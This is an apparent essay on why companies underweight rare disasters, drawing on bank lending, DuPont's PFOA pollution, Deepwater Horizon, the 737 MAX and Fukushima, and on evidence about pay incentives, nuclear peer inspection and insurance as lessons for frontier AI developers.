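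Lending to foreign governments and companies encourages bankers to underweight rare disasters because losses are tiny for years and then enormous. Almost no foreign bonds sold in the United States during the 1920s defaulted before 1930, but by 1937 about 84% of them were in default to some degree. In the 1970s Citibank lost 0.29% on its foreign loans and 0.70% on its domestic ones, which made foreign lending look safer. By the end of 1982, nine large American banks had lent Brazil and Mexico the equivalent of 94% of the banks' capital.

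Competition doesn't correct the error. Suppose a country defaults once every fifty years and its lenders then lose half of what they lent. A careful bank should charge an extra 1% a year to cover the expected loss. A bank that ignores the danger can charge less, win the customers and prosper for decades before a default reveals the mistake.

In Guttentag and Herring's account, bad incentives also helped keep bankers ignorant. Loan officers earned more by lending more this year and would probably be in another job by the time trouble came, so they had no reason to investigate a remote danger. Senior managers thought it was safe not to know, because they made short-term loans and expected to pull out at the first sign of trouble. A single bank could do that, but the borrowers had no means of repaying every bank at once. Banks that expected a government rescue had even less reason to look into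 the risk.

Herring and Wachter later also found disaster myopia in banks' property lending, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Herring points out that commercial property is especially prone to waves of optimism because pessimists cannot easily bet against it and new buildings take two to eight years to complete.

Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can prove a bank suffered from disaster myopia, because nobody knows the true probability of the shock, even afterwards. It is also reasonable to worry somewhat less as quiet years pass. How much less depends on whether the causes of the danger stay the same. Several centuries of records are a good guide to floods on a plain whose landscape and climate haven't changed, but an economy changes so much between crises that a few quiet decades reveal very little about the risk of another.

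### Which explanation fits the bankers

The banking record best fits the explanation that executives misjudged the probability of a crisis. Chief executives kept their shares and managers close to the mortgage market bought bigger houses, when a correct forecast would have led them to do the opposite. The evidence is strongest that they misjudged house prices nationwide, and weaker that they misjudged the quality of particular loans, because some people knew those loans were poor.

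The fact that others bore part of the losses probably contributed too. Deposit insurance, under which the government guarantees savers' money, lets a bank take large risks without losing its depositors. Shareholders keep the gains, while the insurer bears part of the losses. An executive whose interests match the shareholders' may therefore take more risk than is good for the public, which may help explain the poor results at banks whose chief executives had large stakes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite earlier research which found that after bank deregulation in the United States, chief executives' pay became more closely tied to performance, especially at banks with little capital of their own, where shareholders had the most to gain from risk-taking.

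Annual bonuses and regular share sales rewarded bank executives for immediate results. These short horizons probably discouraged them from asking questions more than they led to a deliberate plan, since the executives didn't act as if they knew when to leave.

There is little sign that bankers gave the risk of a general crash its full weight and still judged their lending worthwhile. A single crisis can't rule out that some took a sensible gamble that went wrong. Cheng and colleagues also allow that someone who used all the managers' information rationally might still have missed the bubble.

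### How AI companies differ from banks

Some of the pressures on banks have no close counterpart at a frontier developer. Developers don't take insured deposits, and they differ from large banks in how they are funded. Large banks borrowed about 95% of their funding, according to Bhagat and Bolton, compared with 47% for companies in general. When 95% is borrowed, a 5% fall in the value of a bank's assets wipes out the shareholders, and lenders or taxpayers bear any further loss. An AI company that raises most of its money from shareholders has less of this incentive to gamble.

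Bank executives could also hope for a rescue, and more than half of the banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample received government money. A government could bail out an AI company after a commercial failure or a limited accident, but not after human extinction.

The bankers survived, and most remained rich. The median loss of $5.1 million was about twice the median chief executive's pay for 2006. The prospect of death is a much stronger deterrent, but it works only on people who believe in the danger. The bankers' large stakes didn't protect them from a crash they didn't expect.

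Few bank chiefs warned in public that their own business might bring down the economy. Some heads of AI companies have said that theirs might end in catastrophe, so these executives can't be unaware of the possibility, as Cassano apparently was. If they are making the bankers' mistake, they must be making it in a less obvious way. They might feel safer without lowering their estimates of the risk, like the participants in the near-miss experiments. Or they might assume, as the banks did with their short-term loans, that they will see trouble coming and be able to stop in time.

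## Accident and pollution cases in which managers had warnings

Most bank chiefs seem not to have expected the crash of 2008, but before some other disasters, people inside the company had described the danger in writing. Lawsuits or official inquiries later made these documents public. They help show what managers knew when they went ahead, what a precaution would have cost and who would bear the losses.

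### DuPont's decision in 1984

From 1951, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. It released PFOA into the air and the Ohio River and buried more in landfills. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales trace what the company knew, using thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

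By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

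In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from local homes and public fountains, and tests found PFOA in it. That May the heads of nine business units met the chief toxicologist and legal staff. The business heads could stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to limit the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but decided to carry on without an incinerator. DuPont later more than doubled production.

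### The sums behind it

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each option was worth at the time of the meeting, converting later gains and losses into 1984 values.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | $369 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |

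According to DuPont's own memo of the meeting, the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The figure for harm is deliberately low, covering only the cost of treatment and deaths from six diseases among the 70,000 people living in the most exposed area. Even so, the incinerator was plainly the best choice for society, since it would have kept the profits and prevented much of the harm for a small fraction of what the harm cost.

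The harm mattered to shareholders only if DuPont had to pay for it. DuPont paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in or after 2005. In 1984 a safe investment earned 9.8% a year, so a dollar due in 33 years was worth less than five cents. At that rate, the largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth about $31 million in 1984.

A manager who cares only about shareholders will skip the incinerator if

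*A* > *π* × (*L* + *R*),

where *A* is the cost of the incinerator, *π* is the probability of being caught, *L* is the legal penalty and *R* is the business lost through a damaged reputation. With *R* at zero, the condition is $18.8 million > *π* × $100 million. Polluting was therefore the better choice for shareholders if the chance of being caught was below about 19%.

Much of this result comes from the delay. If DuPont had expected to pay the 2017 settlement after ten years instead of 33, that settlement alone would have counted as $263 million, and the incinerator would have been worth buying at any probability above about 7%. Someone who meant to keep DuPont shares forever would also have discounted the penalty, because money saved in 1984 could earn interest until the penalty was due. Short horizons therefore don't explain the result, and making executives hold their shares for longer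 would not have changed it.

Shapira and Zingales think the chance of being caught was well below 19%, because it took four pieces of bad luck for DuPont to pay as much as it did:

- The victims found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew where to look.
- DuPont's staff had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
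- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a huge health study, which linked PFOA to the six diseases.

If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%. However, this covers only one route to a large penalty, and DuPont could have been caught in other ways. Better evidence of weak enforcement comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without full penalties. The companies filed 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

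The 19% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that an incinerator would have saved DuPont the whole $100 million, although the company had already been polluting for 33 years. A smaller saving would have made the incinerator even less attractive to shareholders, while counting damage to DuPont's reputation would have made it more so.

### What the executives may have believed

Nobody has found a document showing that DuPont's executives made this calculation. Shapira and Zingales accept that the records don't clearly show senior managers choosing to hurt people. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, though it left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales argue that managers expected heavy penalties if caught, citing insiders who called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". But their article dates that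 phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another, so it is weak evidence of what managers expected in 1984.

Some executives may therefore have misjudged the danger. If so, the company did little to correct them. When DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA further in 1991, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer also ran workshops on what staff should avoid writing down.

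The best explanation is that the losses fell on other people. DuPont set strict exposure limits for its own workers, and at the 1984 meeting executives heard that workers' exposure was within them. The memo contains no such assurance about the neighbours. Executives who thought PFOA was harmless would have had little reason to protect anyone. If they cared mainly about the company's costs, they might well have protected its workers first, because illness among them would be easier to trace.

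Short horizons made it even easier to carry on. Directors' bonuses depended on earnings. Of the 29 people on the board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when serious press coverage began. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that linked the other ten to PFOA.

### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation failed

People can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. About 85,000 chemicals are on the market, and DuPont's neighbours learned about PFOA only because the Tennants, a farming family, sued after their cattle died. Even when victims do sue, a company can often pay them to keep its documents confidential, so other victims don't find out. The Tennants' lawyer, Rob Bilott, instead sent what he had found to the EPA.

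The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left American regulators poorly informed. It treated chemicals already in use as safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and it relied on companies to supply that evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several names. When it found PFOA near its plant at levels above its own safety guideline of one part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy that DuPont had hired to carry it out.

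DuPont's reputation protected it for decades. It was the largest employer in the area and an important advertiser in the local press, and other customers walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in. National reporters took an interest only after the lawsuits produced documents they could quote. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, won praise for environmental leadership and later chaired Bank of America and Shell. Shortly before losing the first of thousands of injury cases, DuPont moved the business that had used PFOA into a separate company, then referred journalists' questions to that company.

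Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters companies from causing harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, widely spread and uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar point about diffuse and delayed harms from AI.

### Deepwater Horizon

The oil company BP could not count on decades passing before a risk caused harm. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

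A ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) describes the days before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. BP was 54 days behind schedule and $60 million over budget, and each further day cost it about $1 million. On 19 April 2010, the crew prepared to seal the bottom of the well with cement. They had to apply about five times the manufacturer's specified pressure to get fluid through a blocked valve, and the pressure afterwards was strangely low. A BP engineer on the rig emailed that they had blown something but did not yet know what. BP's senior representative on the rig reported the low pressure to the leader of the wells team, who told him to pump the cement.

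An acoustic test could have checked whether the cement was in the right place. It would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost about $528,000, according to a BP manager, and the contractors who could run it were already on the rig. BP sent them ashore on the morning of 20 April without running it, and the well blew out that evening. The judge, Carl Barbier, found that the test would have revealed the problem and that BP skipped it mainly to save time and money.

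The test would have cost about $1 million, including half a day's delay. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill noted that BP ended up paying tens of billions of dollars. If BP paid $20 billion, the test was worth running as long as it lowered the chance of a blowout by at least one in 20,000. BP's shareholders would have wanted the test, so the decision to skip it can't be explained by losses that fell on outsiders, and the managers seem to have misjudged the risk.

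At least two of the BP employees who voiced doubts on 19 April were on the rig at the time, so their own lives could have been at risk. They may have trusted the remaining safeguards. BP's engineers knew they could repair a bad cement job if they detected it, and the crew still had to run a pressure test. Such trust would resemble the bankers' belief that they could withdraw their loans in time.

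Earlier escapes may have encouraged BP's managers to take risks. In October 2009, while BP was drilling Macondo from another rig with almost no safety margin, fluid surged into the well. The crew regained control, and BP drilled another 100 feet with no margin, without incident, although it knew this could cause an uncontrollable surge. After a second surge in March 2010, a BP geologist complained of a "we can get away with this" attitude and doubted that the team would learn. Participants in the near-miss experiments responded similarly to lucky escapes.

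Investigators disagreed about motives. Barbier called a later decision to drill a final 100 feet dangerous and motivated by profit. But Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) reports that members of the presidential commission did not believe individual workers had consciously put profit before safety. The skipped test is compatible with either view. BP's written procedure called for the test only if fluid had escaped during cementing, and none appeared to have escaped. When the wells team leader asked at a meeting whether to run it anyway, nobody said yes. Pressure from an expensive schedule can lead people to accept a reassuring sign without consciously deciding to take a risk.

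### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's mistake was in a new product, the 737 MAX, which it designed under pressure from its European competitor, Airbus. The plane entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between its nose and the oncoming air. False readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

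Boeing had a warning about the 737 Max in 2012. Fortune (2020) reports that a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. AirInsight reports that Boeing did not have to share the test result with its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

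Boeing also had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Courthouse News reports that in 2011 the company promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed extra training. That is a rough price for one precaution, simulator training on the new aircraft. It would be about 1% of the average price per plane in Lion Air's $22 billion order for 230 planes that year. On an order of 200 planes, the discount would total $200 million, enough for managers to resist the training but far less than the cost of two crashes and a grounded fleet.

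This case also looks more like misjudgement than a deliberate transfer of losses to others, because investigators quickly trace the cause of most crashes. Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with an MCAS malfunction, although most pilots didn't know the system existed and Boeing's own test pilot had struggled with one. The House committee found that the engineer in charge of the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Errors are easier to leave uncorrected when they save a company money, and the regulator didn't correct this one either. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

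Democratic staff wrote the House report. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the aircraft's approval followed the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate.

The day before the Lion Air disaster, MCAS nearly caused the same plane to crash. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain later recorded the warning messages but not how the crew had saved the plane, so the next crew lacked that information. After the Lion Air crash, airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing and the FAA considered what to do, and a second MAX crashed. Anyone who expects AI companies to stop after a first serious accident needs a reason to think they would respond faster than Boeing and the FAA did.

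### TEPCO and the 15.7-metre wave

In 2002 a Japanese government body published an assessment of the long-term risk of large earthquakes. A subsidiary of the electricity company TEPCO used it in 2008 to estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO had still not protected the plant against such a wave when a tsunami flooded it in March 2011 and caused a nuclear disaster. Shareholders argued in court that precautions such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground would have prevented the disaster, the Taipei Times (2025) reports.

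Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion. *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (Asahi Shimbun, 2022) reports that the court considered the government's assessment reliable and held that nuclear operators must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote, because the damage could cause the country to collapse. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. It found that the predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (MarketBeat, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

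Criminal courts had already acquitted three former Tepco executives of negligence, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* reports. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *News Watch* argues that later rulings have followed a 2022 Supreme Court decision that cleared the government of responsibility, so these decisions are not entirely independent.

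The judges disagreed partly about how much evidence should oblige a company to guard against a catastrophe. Suppose protecting the plant would have cost ¥100 billion and an accident would cost TEPCO the ¥13.3 trillion in the award. Protection would have been worthwhile for the company if it prevented an accident with at least a 0.75% chance of happening over the plant's remaining life. An estimate can be far from certain and still justify believing the risk is that high. But if such a wave had a one-in-500 chance of arriving in any year, three more years of study would have added a risk of only 0.6%, which an executive might honestly have thought acceptable.

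TEPCO's executives may therefore have misjudged the probability, or they may have considered the estimate and reasonably found it too speculative. The outcome doesn't show which, because a one-in-500 event sometimes happens. The award would also have been a poor deterrent, since no four people could pay ¥13.3 trillion.

### How often do ignored warnings end in disaster?

All four cases became famous because something went badly wrong. Suppose that nine out of ten large engineering projects produce an email in which somebody worries about a danger. Investigators will find such an email after about nine out of ten disasters, even if the worried employees are no better than chance at predicting them. To learn whether ignoring a warning makes disaster more likely, researchers would have to compare projects where managers ignored warnings with projects where they acted on them, including all the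 projects that ended well.

Many similar warnings seem not to be followed by a disaster. Deepwater Horizon had successfully drilled about 50 wells before Macondo, and the district court recognised that companies do not always run the acoustic test after cementing. International Business Times' *BP, firms made risky decisions before spill* reports that the presidential commission blamed problems throughout the industry, which implies that other companies were working in similar ways without a blowout. Near misses also attract less attention. Fitzsimmons's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* describes an "eerily similar" incident in the North Sea four months before the Macondo blowout that took eight months to become public.

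Pollution cases have the opposite bias. PFOA was harming people whether or not anyone found out, and DuPont is famous because somebody exposed it. Companies that successfully hid such harm are missing from the record, so the known cases may understate how often pollution is profitable. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its good reputation and long-term outlook made it an unlikely offender, and they don't claim to measure how common profitable pollution is.

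Hindsight also changes how people read documents. In the best-known email from the Macondo well, an engineer wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". He was discussing the use of six devices to centre a pipe when a contractor had calculated with a computer model that 21 were needed. His colleagues had favoured six because they believed the extra ones could come loose and jam the pipe. Barbier found that the decision had not caused the cement to fail. In the DuPont litigation, Bilott searched more than 690,000 documents for evidence against the company, and Shapira and Zingales rely heavily on his book about the case. The most damaging sentences in such a large collection don't show what most employees usually thought.

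Comparisons with companies that took precautions would help, but good ones are scarce. 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, announced around 2000 that it would stop making the chemical, and DuPont began making its own. According to Shapira and Zingales, 3M made the announcement only because an employee had taken concerns to the regulator, so it is not a clear example of a company heeding a warning that its customer ignored.

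The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the 2011 earthquake. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely after a tsunami of about 13 metres. But Tohoku Electric had chosen the high site decades before the government's 2002 assessment. Onagawa is good evidence that high ground protects a plant from tsunamis, but it doesn't show how Tohoku Electric's managers would have treated a new and disputed estimate for a plant already running on low ground. To act on such an estimate, TEPCO's managers would have had to spend money on a working plant and perhaps admit that it had been unsafe for years.

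## What happened when pay, ownership or oversight changed

Executives who take big risks may differ from cautious ones in temperament and beliefs as well as in pay, so comparing companies can't show which of these mattered. A change in incentives is a stronger test, because many of the same people face the same danger before and after it. If they become more careful when their pay vests later or when inspectors start grading them, their beliefs alone did not determine how much weight they gave the danger.

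The test is imperfect because beliefs can change along with incentives. Inspectors bring new information, and a new owner may bring new managers. If behaviour stays the same, the change in incentives may have been too small to matter.

### Close votes on long-term pay

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, examined 808 proposals for American companies to rely more on long-term pay, such as shares that executives can't sell for some years. Shareholders voted on these proposals between 1997 and 2012. A company where 50.1% of votes are in favour, as happened at the telecommunications firm Lucent in 2005, is probably much like one where 49.9% are, whereas companies where these proposals pass easily differ from those where they fail badly. Flammer and Bansal found no significant differences in size, profits, pay or research spending, before the vote, between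 companies where a proposal narrowly passed and those where one narrowly failed.

On the day of the vote, companies where a proposal narrowly passed had share returns 1.14 percentage points higher than companies where one narrowly failed. At the median company, that was worth about $160 million. Profits dipped slightly at first, though this could be due to chance, but two to four years later the return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher. In the year after the vote, research spending rose by about 0.5% of assets, compared with average research spending of 3.9% of assets.

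Chief executives were not noticeably more likely to leave after a shareholder proposal narrowly passed, so mostly the same people were making different choices. Executives on both sides of the threshold had also received almost the same message from their shareholders. Different beliefs are therefore unlikely to explain the change, and short horizons had probably been preventing some worthwhile investment.

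Only 65 votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold for passing, and all the companies had activist shareholders. The votes weren't binding, but long-term pay rose substantially after proposals passed.

The study doesn't show that longer horizons make executives more careful. After a narrow vote in favour, a larger share of companies' patents were either highly cited or hardly cited, and companies produced more patents in fields that were new to them. A frontier developer whose executives had longer horizons might likewise spend more on ambitious AI systems and no more on safety. Ratings of how the companies treated employees and the environment improved, but the index counts good practices without subtracting harmful ones, so a company could raise its score without reducing any danger.

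### Making bankers wait for their bonuses

After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to lengthen bankers' time horizons by law. From 2016, British rules made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses and required banks to be able to take bonuses back for at least seven years. In 2025 regulators shortened the longest wait to four years. Outside banking, the British government proposed in 2017 to raise the minimum vesting period for executives' shares from three years to five, according to VoxEU.

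Deferring pay deters people from taking risks that are likely to materialise before the money arrives. If a trading strategy has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, a banker who must wait seven years for a bonus has only a 48% chance of collecting it. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, the banker has a 97% chance of collecting the bonus, so the delay does little to deter the risk. Long waits also did little to restrain the long-serving executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, who could sell older awards.

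Since 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to adopt policies for recovering executive pay based on misstated accounts. A company that took a reckless risk but reported its profits accurately would have nothing to recover under that rule.

Evidence on the effects is mixed. Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in 2015 that companies which voluntarily adopted recovery policies manipulated their accounts less, but relied more on business decisions that raise earnings, such as cutting research. In a theoretical model, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp found that a moderate compulsory delay in pay can make bank managers more careful, while a very long one can make them less careful. Managers want compensation for waiting, so rewarding careful work becomes more expensive and the bank may accept less of it. The effect of the post-crisis rules on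 real banks is hard to measure because governments also made banks hold more capital and supervised them more closely.

### A safety bonus in a year of disaster

A company can reward safety directly instead of delaying pay. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) report that 12% of S&P 500 companies tied executives' pay to social or environmental goals in 2004, and 37% did in 2013. The practice was more common in high-emission industries such as mining and oil. Companies that adopted it became more valuable and used more long-term language in their annual filings. But they chose to adopt it, so this is weaker evidence than the close votes, and the change in language doesn't show that they reduced their risks.

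Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, tied part of its executives' bonuses to safety. Nine of the 11 people who died on the rig in 2010 were Transocean employees. The company nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, and its top executives received about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

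The bonus depended on how often incidents occurred across the company and how severe they could have been. An injury rate counts a death and a broken finger as one case each. If a company with 20,000 workers has 150 injuries one year and 130 the next, its injury rate falls by 13%, even if nine of the 130 are deaths in a single explosion.

A bonus like this gives executives a reason to prevent ordinary injuries, but it is much less useful against disasters, which call for different precautions. An AI company that paid bonuses for fewer user complaints or fewer offensive answers could make the same mistake, and its staff might also report fewer problems. Some people have proposed paying the staff who evaluate AI risks in cash rather than shares, so that at least their verdicts don't affect the value of their own holdings.

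### Nuclear plants under new owners

The deregulation of American electricity markets provides a test of what happens when safety failures become more expensive for the owner. Before the late 1990s, regulators generally set prices that let utilities recover their costs. About half the country's nuclear reactors then passed to companies that sold power at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales.

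Relative to the other reactors, those with new owners had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. Their workers were also exposed to less radiation. All these events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The reactors with new owners also produced more electricity, even though running for longer might have increased their risk of accidents.

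Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor earns nothing. In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), the running cost of a nuclear plant is about $15 per megawatt-hour and typical wholesale prices are $50 to $60. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for a day loses

1,000 × 24 × ($55 − $15) = $960,000,

plus the cost of repairs. A utility under price regulation had less reason to worry, because it could recover its costs from customers. On the Deepwater Horizon, a day spent on precautions cost BP about $1 million. At a nuclear plant, a day lost through carelessness costs the owner about the same.

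Very high prices could reverse this incentive. In the summer of 2011, wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the same reactor would earn about $3 million in an hour, as much as it earns in three ordinary days. Taylor and Wolak warn that an owner might then keep running a plant that ought to shut down. Hausman adds that the owner of a plant facing closure might skip repairs, since there is little future income to protect.

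Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the size of the improvement. They re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns and, after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, found a much smaller effect, which lost statistical significance when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Neither side found that safety got worse, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

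Any improvement may not be due to incentives alone. The number of companies operating American reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, so many plants probably gained more experienced managers.

Hausman also stresses that the profit motive protects the public only where a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant. Otherwise, an owner might save money on maintenance and keep selling power. The law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so they have too little reason of their own to prevent one. Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a disaster. Transocean's record gives reason to question that assumption.

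### Inspection by other nuclear companies

The nuclear industry already inspected both groups of reactors in Hausman's study. After a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that complying with regulations was not enough and recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

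The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluated each nuclear plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. INPO's inspectors assess the staff, equipment, procedures and management, and brief the company's chief executive in person. At an annual meeting, the chief executives see every company's INPO grade, from one (best) to five (worst). One chief executive called the system "management by embarrassment" and described the discomfort of those at the bottom.

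INPO cannot legally close a plant, but it can put heavy pressure on a company. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, inspectors found that managers were not enforcing standards. Later evaluations again found serious problems, even after INPO's president had met privately with the chief executive. INPO then convened an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's leaders, and the board pushed the company's top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out INPO's recommendations, and safety improved.

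INPO's system depends on secrecy. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their criticism because chief executives feared the consequences of blunt reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the company concerned, and its head said discussions became more candid. This secrecy means the public learns less. Over two years, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided about 12 times not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

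Claims Journal (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time three decades later. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its own oversight in the same period, and new pricing schemes rewarded reliability. INPO inspected the whole industry, so its effect can't be measured against comparable American plants that it didn't inspect.

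Nuclear companies had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's safety. Electricity can come from other sources, so another accident might have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which a government can't shut down because the economy depends on it too heavily. AI companies may likewise become harder to shut down as more of the economy relies on them.

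### How much insurance added

Insurance gave nuclear companies another reason to watch their competitors. Under a 1975 law, the owners of all other large reactors must help pay if an accident at one costs more than its private insurance covers. The most they could owe rose from $5 million per reactor at first to $95.8 million by 2005, according to the NRC. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this arrangement led the companies to create INPO, and says that a plant outside the scheme would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

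INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the utilities set up themselves. NEIL covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement power. In 1991 the insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive the evaluations, so the link between inspection and insurance was weakest for losses to outsiders.

A bad evaluation could in principle lead to a higher premium, but this was probably a minor incentive. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for a plant in Texas set an annual premium of $1,323,600. Even if a bad grade had doubled it, the extra cost would have been less than the income a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses in a day and a half of downtime, at the prices Taylor and Wolak give. The policy also allowed NEIL to demand up to five times the premium later, which gave the plant's owner a modest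 financial interest in how the insurer's other members behaved. Chief executives were probably influenced more by the fear of having their plants shut down and of being humiliated in front of their peers.

### Insuring frontier AI

Some people hope that insurers could make AI companies more careful. A premium turns a possible loss in the distant future into a bill this year. Suppose an AI company has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs it $10 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, and a precaution that costs $4 million a year would halve the risk. An executive with a short horizon may decline the precaution, because the company will probably go decades without an accident either way. If an insurer charges $15 million a year for full cover and halves the price for companies that take the precaution, the company saves $7.5 million this year by spending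 $4 million.

Insurance could correct both a short horizon and an executive's misjudgement of the risk, since the insurer's estimate of that risk determines the price. But the insurer must be able to see whether the company is taking precautions. If it charges every company the same, an insured company saves nothing by being careful and no longer pays for its own accidents. Economists call the resulting drop in care moral hazard.

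In an article on regulation by insurance, Trout examines when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect companies, set safety conditions, refuse cover, fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But they have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurance has the most to offer against catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. Customers don't punish the company much for such accidents, and psychological biases are strongest when disasters are rare.

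But those are also the accidents with the least data for setting a price. An insurer that has never seen an AI catastrophe can misjudge its probability just as an executive can. Competition could make this worse, as it did among banks lending abroad, by favouring the most optimistic insurer. Trout therefore recommends that governments require a few leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. A single insurer would have less reason to cut prices, and each developer, as a part-owner, would have a reason to object if another were careless, as nuclear companies do.

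Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without a law. The insurer would also depend on the developers it was supposed to discipline, and INPO's inspectors softened their reports under similar pressure.

### Where insurers' money runs out

In 1957, before the nuclear industry had built many plants, private insurers could offer at most $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident, far less than a major one might cost. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's total liability at $560 million. Power companies and their suppliers had indicated they probably wouldn't take part without such a cap. Insurance and public guarantees therefore helped a dangerous industry get started, as well as providing money for accidents.

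Reactor owners gradually took over the government's share. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, each liable for up to $5 million, and private insurers were providing $160 million. Together these came to

80 × $5 million + $160 million = $560 million,

which covered the whole capped liability without public money. The arrangement works because an accident at one reactor leaves most of the other owners able to pay.

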